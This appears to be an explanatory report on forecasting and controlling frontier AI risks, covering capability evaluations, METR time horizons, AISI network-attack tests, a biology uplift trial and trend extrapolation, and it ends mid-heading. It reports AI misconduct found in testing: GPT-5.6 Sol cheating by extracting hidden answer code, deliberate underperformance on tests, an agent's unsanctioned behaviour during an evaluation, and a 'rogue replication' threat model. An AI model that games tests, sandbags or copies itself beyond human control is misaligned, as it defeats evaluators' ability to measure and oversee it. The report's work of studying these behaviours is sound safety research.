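# What researchers need in order to predict and control emerging AI risks, and how that capacity can be built

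## What it means to predict and control an AI risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models learn from very large amounts of data, and they can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. These abilities can also do damage, since a model that writes software can write code to break into computer systems, and one that summarises biology papers might help somebody build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts worked on, uses the term "emerging risks" for dangers that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these risks already cause documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

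Predicting an emerging AI risk means estimating how far it has developed and when it is likely to develop further. Controlling it means using technical methods to keep the likelihood or severity of harm low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in standards, defines risk in these terms, which come from ordinary safety engineering. The paper also finds that frontier AI safety lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast, and that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models. Scientists therefore have no settled rules for judging whether a new model is safe enough.

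### Models, agents and thresholds

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product around it, with its user interface and filters. Developers can put protections in either. An agent is an AI that makes plans and carries them out over many steps, for example by creating files, acting on the web or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. When an agent goes wrong, people have less time to step in before it does damage.

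Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. In reinforcement learning, a widely used form of training, the model attempts a task and receives a score, such as a person's rating of its answer or the result of a program testing its code. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score measures only part of what the developer wants. Too much training on human approval, for instance, can produce a model that flatters or deceives. Bengio and colleagues cite this mismatch as one reason developers cannot always predict what a new model will do.

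So scientists have to test for abilities that they did not design. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the best performance they can from it, using better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power. This is called elicitation. Propensity is what a model tends to do on its own. For example, a model may be able to write a fraudulent email but rarely write one unasked.

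A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or stop. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage AI risks, and the wording differs between them. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, a model at OpenAI's "High" level needs security controls and safeguards, while Meta does not release a model at its "High" level. Unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, the companies typically do not put an explicit number on the risk they would accept.

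A safeguard is any technical measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or monitor accounts for signs of misuse. None of these works in every case, so developers often combine several. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

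### Who the frontline scientists are

Here, "frontline scientists" means the researchers and engineers who test, study or safeguard frontier models. The phrase has no standard definition. The Singapore glossary has no entry for it, and Tegmark and colleagues warn that even common terms vary in meaning across the field. Their list of contributors gives a fair picture of who does the work. It includes staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, of independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and of universities including MIT and Tsinghua.

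Scientists at AI companies have the most information about the models. They can know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and companies never share much of this. They also work with internal models more capable than those the public can use. They can retrain a model, add a filter or argue for a delay. But their employer can lose market share if it delays a release, which puts pressure on the scientists whose job is to find reasons for delay.

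Scientists in government institutes can test models, in some cases before release, and can take the results directly to ministers and officials. Their access depends largely on what developers agree, or are legally required, to show them. Independent evaluators face similar limits on access. They can publish findings that a company would rather not disclose, but they cannot change the company's model themselves.

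University researchers can choose their questions more freely than company researchers, but they usually have fewer resources. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university group cannot build its own to check a company's claims. It can study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but these may not be the models that worry people most.

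### Five stages of a risk

Researchers need to do different work on a harm that no model can yet cause than on one that has already happened. The working scale below, which was made for this report and does not come from any published standard, marks the steps between the two. The example throughout is an AI agent that breaks into company networks.

1. **Absent.** Testers push the model hard and it cannot do any important part of the task.
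2. **Partial success in tests.** The model manages some steps, say finding a weakness in the software, but cannot finish the attack or needs an expert's help.
3. **Full success in tests.** The model completes the whole attack on a practice network.
4. **Usable by real actors.** People outside the laboratory could get the same result against real targets, with the skill and money they actually have. Where the danger comes from the model's own conduct, the model could do it in the settings where it really runs.
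5. **Harm observed.** Somebody has documented an actual case.

The scale applies to a particular harm, so a field such as cybersecurity will span several stages at once. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That is full success if the task is to find weaknesses, but only partial success if it is to break in. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

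Much of the disagreement among experts is about whether a model's success in tests means that real actors could use it to cause harm. A test of hacking ability may use a practice network that no defenders are watching. A model may give correct laboratory instructions to somebody who could never obtain the materials, and in biology it is still hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining them holds people back. For some risks, the evidence supports only a range of conclusions. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, because their tests were inconclusive.

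A risk does not have to pass through the stages in order, either. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. The first sign of such a fault could well be harm to a user. A risk can also move backwards when a safeguard puts an ability out of ordinary users' reach, and forwards again when somebody removes the safeguard. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall copies of these models.

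### Lead time and response time

Knowing the stage of a risk helps only if there is time to do something about the next one. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the point when a threshold is crossed. A warning is usable when it is specific enough to act on and reaches someone with the authority to act. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, includes early-warning evaluations with their own alert thresholds. Response time is the time it takes after the warning to test the model properly, decide what to do, build a safeguard and check that it works.

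Technical control is possible only if the lead time exceeds the response time. If a warning comes four months before an AI system gains a dangerous ability and the response takes six months, the ability will exist for two months without protection.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Scientists may have plenty of time and still fail to find a safeguard that works, or they may find one that the company declines to use. Preparing a safeguard before any warning arrives is one way to meet the condition, because it shortens the response, but someone must have guessed correctly which danger to prepare for.

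### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model of what a society needs to develop AI safely. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks the range and the frontier and forecasts where further development will put them. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

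Carlsmith compares this to an expedition through a dark cave where some surfaces have slime on them that releases poison gas when anyone touches it. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a rather weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

The table shows which work falls under each factor. The last column, which ties the factors to lead time and response time, is an addition to Carlsmith's scheme.

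| Factor | Work that belongs to it | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | Shaping a model's behaviour in training; limiting what it can reach; strengthening outside defences | A working safeguard is ready sooner |
| Risk evaluation | Tests of capability and propensity; forecasts; safety cases | The warning comes earlier |
| Capability restraint | Caution inside a company; limits on computing power; agreements between developers; enforcement by governments | The crossing comes later |

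Most frontline scientists work on safety progress and risk evaluation. They can supply the evidence for restraint, but managers and governments decide whether to exercise it. Safety progress and risk evaluation overlap, since making a system safe and finding out whether it is safe involve much of the same research.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves a lot out. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of degree. He is mainly concerned with the danger that people lose control of AI systems, though he thinks the model extends to other risks that grow with capability. There are also many developers, and a careless one can cause harm even if the others are careful. Scientists can only estimate the safety range, using imperfect tests whose adequacy is itself in question, so a developer can leave the range without noticing.

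In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) comes close to stating the timing condition. He writes that safety progress takes time and that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage's systems safe. His argument for restraint starts from this claim. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the paper.

### Why learning from accidents may not be enough

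Many industries became safe by learning from accidents, without meeting any such condition in advance. *The History of System Safety* describes the method of early aviation as "fly-fix-fly", in which designers built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, fixed the fault and flew again.

Learning from accidents eventually made flying very safe. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, but about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation since the first powered flights. The industry installed warning systems for pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear, for example, only after this had caused accidents. Prediction came late, in 1997, when companies, unions and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which pooled safety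 data across competing airlines and looked for dangerous trends before they led to a crash. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights, and staff can report problems anonymously and without punishment. Higgins would like AI companies to copy this arrangement.

In the 1950s, each engineer on the American Atlas and Titan missile programmes was responsible for the reliability of his own component, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, traces the discipline of system safety to losses like these. Its practitioners look for hazards from the first design stage onwards and try to remove them before anything goes wrong, because new and complex systems give little opportunity to learn from long experience.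 When they lack precise probabilities, they use rough judgements of likelihood. Leveson argues that these are usually adequate at an early stage, so a prediction can be useful even if it isn't a number.

Frontier AI resembles the missile case in some ways. Developers may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating what it did wrong. A fault in one widely used model can reach hospitals, banks and schools at the same time. For the most severe risks, even one accident might be too harmful to accept as a way to learn. Leveson argued more generally in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that learning from accidents needs to be supplemented with more emphasis on preventing the first one.

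There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. System safety itself grew out of accidents, so its history hardly shows that engineers can foresee everything without first learning from failures. Missile engineers also had drawings that let them trace how one part might affect another, whereas AI researchers often cannot explain how a given input leads to a given output. The early steam industry may be the closer parallel. Leveson recounts that high-pressure boilers kept exploding in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that technical fixes failed because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. Accident rates fell quickly once engineers understood this, well after the middle of the century.

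Incident data is still useful. Fraud, bad advice and faulty code are frequent and mostly limited in scale, and Higgins's proposal seems sound for harms like these. It is much less useful against a harm that must not happen even once.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

If scientists cannot wait for accidents, policymakers will often have to decide before they have proof. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their survey covers evidence published before December 2025 and deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it does not resolve the dilemma. It does show that the evidence is uneven. Researchers have solid data from real use for some cyber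 risks, but rely on models, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities.

In 2025, the developers who could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons released the models with additional safeguards, rather than withholding them or waiting for proof. They could do this because they had safeguards to add. But stronger safeguards can make a model less useful, including for legitimate work, and the developers still did not know whether their models had crossed the threshold.

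## Measuring how far a dangerous capability has developed

Scientists rely mainly on capability evaluations to place a risk in one of the first three stages. An evaluation has six steps: testers describe the harm they are worried about, choose tasks to represent it, draw out the model's full ability, measure how well people do on the same tasks, score the results, and compare them with a threshold. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

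### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who or what might cause a harm, how they might cause it, and which steps an AI model would make easier. METR, a non-profit research organisation, used two threat models when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. These were the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and keeps running outside human control. METR judged that the model's advance over its predecessors posed a low risk under both threat models.

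Writing a threat model takes people with first-hand knowledge of the harm, such as virologists or professional hackers. The work often goes wrong when testers examine whichever part of the route to harm is easiest to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that most public studies of AI and dangerous biology had people write plans or look up information. Someone with an excellent plan may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish, but the few studies that put people in a laboratory were very small or short.

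Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they use substitute tasks. METR mostly uses software tasks to study autonomous AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 of them. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes a person about eight hours. A computer program scores every answer.

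Good tasks need clear instructions and a scoring program without loopholes, and even experienced teams get these wrong. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, under the name Time Horizon 1.1, it also removed 15 old tasks and changed 53. Most of these had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. GPT-5's result rose by 55% after the revision, although the model was the same. METR attributes shifts like this mainly to the change of tasks and random noise.

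Automatic scoring also limits what testers can ask models to do. Real work often has no single right answer and involves other people, and mistakes have consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. The tasks therefore probably overstate models' ability while still showing the direction of change. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived that the results reveal almost nothing about AI's effect on real jobs, but that seems too strong given this evidence. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison can't show how models do where success is a matter of opinion.

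A model may also succeed at a task from memory, because the task or its solution was online and ended up in the training data. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, written by someone who created one of METR's tasks, points out that METR labels some tasks fully private but cannot be sure that a contributor hasn't reused the idea elsewhere. A METR researcher replied in the comments that only 32 of the 170 tasks had this label, too few to give a precise result by themselves.

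### Getting the best out of the model

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first try out scaffolds on a small practice set of tasks and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times per task on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the scaffold to the tasks used for measurement. They also check whether the model had enough tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks.

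Measuring a dangerous capability requires engineers who can tell whether a model lacks an ability or just has a badly configured tool. Their tests will underestimate the model if they stop too soon or use too little computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its most demanding cyber tests, and it expects models would do even better with more. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that runs the model during a test. When METR moved to new testing software, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had significantly lower average scores on the same tasks.

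One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failure is evidence only about how the model performs in the setup tested. A model could also underperform on purpose, particularly if it can tell a test from real use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for deliberate underperformance.

Strong elicitation can make the test itself dangerous. AISI has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October 2026 it described changes it had made to secure its testing environment. Teams that evaluate dangerous capabilities now need security engineers as well as people who understand AI.

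### Timing people on the same tasks

A 60% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR measures difficulty by paying skilled people to do the tasks and timing them, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does.

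How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. In a small experiment with METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Dropping the unsuccessful attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the recorded times leave out many of the slowest workers. In the two sets with the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. The task contributor explains that people could abandon a task and that METR mostly ended attempts at about eight hours.

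When nobody finishes a task, METR estimates how long a person would take. The contributor has little faith in these estimates because METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Excluding all the estimated tasks barely changed the overall trend in 2025, but that is less reassuring now. Tasks of eight hours or more are the ones that separate the strongest models, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of that length in Time Horizon 1.1.

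### The time horizon

METR combines the AI and human results into one number, the time horizon. It first counts each AI attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the AI has to reach a level that represents human performance. Then, for each model, METR fits this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part inside the brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

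Suppose an imaginary model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.86. For a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 is about 1.39, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.19, and σ(1.19) is about 0.77, so the model should succeed in about 77% of attempts. For an eight-hour task, the difference is −1.39 and the predicted success rate is 23%. The model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, one fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

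People often misread a model's time horizon. It measures how difficult a task is, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time. The model has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chance varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For a dangerous task, knowing which of these groups it falls into matters more than knowing the average success rate.

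The formula also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but it grew roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

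A model's time horizon on software tasks does not carry over to other fields. METR's original tasks all involved software engineering or research, so *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas including self-driving and computer use. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable work would differ by several orders of magnitude. A model's result on METR's tasks is weak evidence of how much it could help someone trying to grow a virus.

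### When the tasks run out

A test saturates when it becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. This is close to the highest score possible, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

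The time horizon saturates in a different way. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails. Without enough of them, the upper end of the estimate is poorly constrained. In May 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks ran to 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was already imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved that estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

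In June 2026, cheating made the uncertainty much worse. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
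|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

None of these ways of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure, METR's normal practice, could understate the model's ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

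Detecting cheating takes a lot of work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to find suspicious behaviour in the records, and several people then check the flagged cases. Any cheating they miss inflates the model's score.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. Because the horizon was unusable, METR relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

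This judgement was probably reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement. A trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it, and evaluations should detect sudden jumps, among other things. The test scores also came from the company whose model was being evaluated.

Imprecision matters less when a model is far below the threshold. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than six hours, so METR could call the model low-risk without a precise figure. Evaluators need more precision as models approach a threshold, but they are running out of tasks hard enough to provide it.

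### What longer tasks would cost

The obvious remedy, building longer tasks, would be expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to do it, since some would have to leave their jobs.

A useful set of tasks would cost far more. Three successful human attempts at each of 20 tasks, at 160 hours per attempt, would take 9,600 hours and cost $480,000 at the minimum rate. If half the attempts failed after the full 160 hours, the total would double to 19,200 hours (nearly ten years of full-time work for one person) and $960,000. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere for expert work, those 19,200 hours would cost about $2.9 million. These rough estimates exclude the cost of designing the tasks. For comparison, one METR researcher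 put spending on human attempts for the original study at over $150,000, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) suggested a budget of around $5 million for all the organisation's capability research in 2026.

METR has also tried a measure that needs no new human attempts at long tasks. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a person produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. From the records of an existing public contest and interviews with two contributors, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Unlike pass-or-fail tasks, the measure has no ceiling, but so far it covers only one narrow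 problem, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Scoring tasks like this draws on expert judgement, which automatic scoring leaves out, but it takes up experts' time with every new model.

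Evidence from real work also suggests that clean tasks overstate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Such data are biased by which jobs employees choose to hand over, and they describe ordinary use rather than a model's full ability.

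### Breaking into a simulated network

Cyber capability is easier to place on the five-stage scale, because testers can build a whole target and see whether the model takes it over. Taking over AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and is explicitly told to attack.

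Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which put it in the second stage, partial success. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. This put AI in the third stage, full success in tests, for the harm of taking over a small, undefended network from the inside.

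The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the earlier version's three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and the newer version's six with a rate of 26% to 88%, so these figures alone don't prove that the newer version was better. But it was also the first model to finish AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluation therefore describes one version of a model, and developers can change a model without renaming it.

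It is harder to say whether this capability has reached the fourth stage, where real actors could use it against real targets, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Reaching the fourth stage also depends on whether attackers can get hold of the model. The capability seems close to that stage when an attacker has access to both the model and the network of a badly protected business.

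AISI's other cyber tests, which cover narrower tasks such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, show how quickly models can saturate a test. Only six of these tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but results under it understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

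Harder tests still show differences between the newest models. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI is building networks with active defences, which should provide better evidence about the fourth stage.

### A laboratory trial with novices

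To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology, researchers have to compare novices who have AI with novices who don't. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from, and the researchers had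 registered their main outcome in advance.

Success meant completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate to about a quarter of the control group's, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

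The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect from the models of the time, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Using one statistical model for all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further in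 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On the five-stage scale, these results look like weak evidence of partial success.

The trial left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. These simplifications made the work easier for both groups. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined person with more practice might have got more help from the same models.

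### What a 2025 result says about 2026 models

A null result from mid-2025 models does not show that 2026 models are safe. How well the result applies to newer models depends on what held the participants back, and the trial provides some evidence about that.

Part of the problem was that the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials in the DNA task. More accurate models would remove this obstacle, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools had already reduced such errors by the time they published. Another part was that participants could not always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. This may improve as people gain experience with AI and as models get better at prompting users for missing information.

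The remaining obstacle was physical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. Better written answers may do little to teach this skill, so a 2026 model that scores much higher on biology exams would not necessarily be that much more helpful to a novice in the laboratory. The same should hold for later models, at least until AI can guide people's movements through video or operate the equipment itself.

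The upper limit of 2.62 may not hold for newer models, because it describes models from the summer of 2025 as used by these participants. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Evaluating a 2026 model requires a new trial. It would need more participants or easier tasks, so that enough people finish, and it should include some people who are already good at working with AI.

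## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

Evaluations describe existing models, so to estimate lead time, scientists also have to predict what models will do months from now. They can extend a measured trend to predict when models will reach a given score. They can use a small test to estimate how often a model will do something rare once millions of people use it. Or they can poll experts and practised forecasters, who can put a probability on almost any event that someone can define.

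### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate:

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T)

Here h0 is the horizon at the start, T is the doubling time and h(t) is the horizon after time t. To find out how long it takes to reach some level H, turn the formula round:

t = T · log2(H/h0)

In May 2026, METR's tasks could reliably measure horizons of up to 16 hours. A working month is 167 hours, about 10.4 times as long, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is about 3.4 doublings away from a one-month horizon. How long those doublings take depends on the doubling time, T, and published values of T differ by more than a factor of two.

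| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | About 665 days |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | About 440 days |
| 4 months | AISI's analysis of METR's data, models since late 2024 | About 410 days |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | About 300 days |

Counting from May 2026, the fastest of these rates leads to a working month in March 2027 and the slowest to March 2028.

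The disagreement comes largely from the choice of starting year. Progress sped up around 2024, so a long history includes an older, slower pace, while a short one rests on only a few models. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because GPT-4's estimates went down and GPT-5's went up.

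An error in the starting value has a simpler effect. Doubling h0 brings the date forward by one doubling time, however distant the target is. METR (2026) estimates that the selection of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. With a four-month doubling time, that makes the date uncertain by four months either way. If the starting value could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, a proportionally narrower range than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would take between about 195 and 525 days to reach a working month, even if the doubling time were exactly right.

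Some of the errors probably inflate the leading models' horizons. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy, and the longest estimates tend to be too high. METR's rough correction would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out any cut from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut would delay the forecast date by about two months.

The formula also holds only if growth stays exponential. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, looks exponential in its early part, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data in advance when progress will slow.

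Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common argument that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter replied that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks with little supervision can't necessarily lead a huge project for years. This is a good objection because longer tasks may require skills that shorter ones never exercise.

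More recent figures already exceed the 16-hour starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, a horizon of one working month is about two doublings away, or some 225 days. The current horizon and the doubling time are both second-hand and approximate, so this estimate is rough.

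The main weakness of extrapolation is that companies don't define their thresholds in hours. Someone has to decide which time horizon corresponds to, say, fully automated AI research, and there is no agreed way to do this. AISI states that the trend it reports in AI's cyber ability does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

### From a small test to a large deployment

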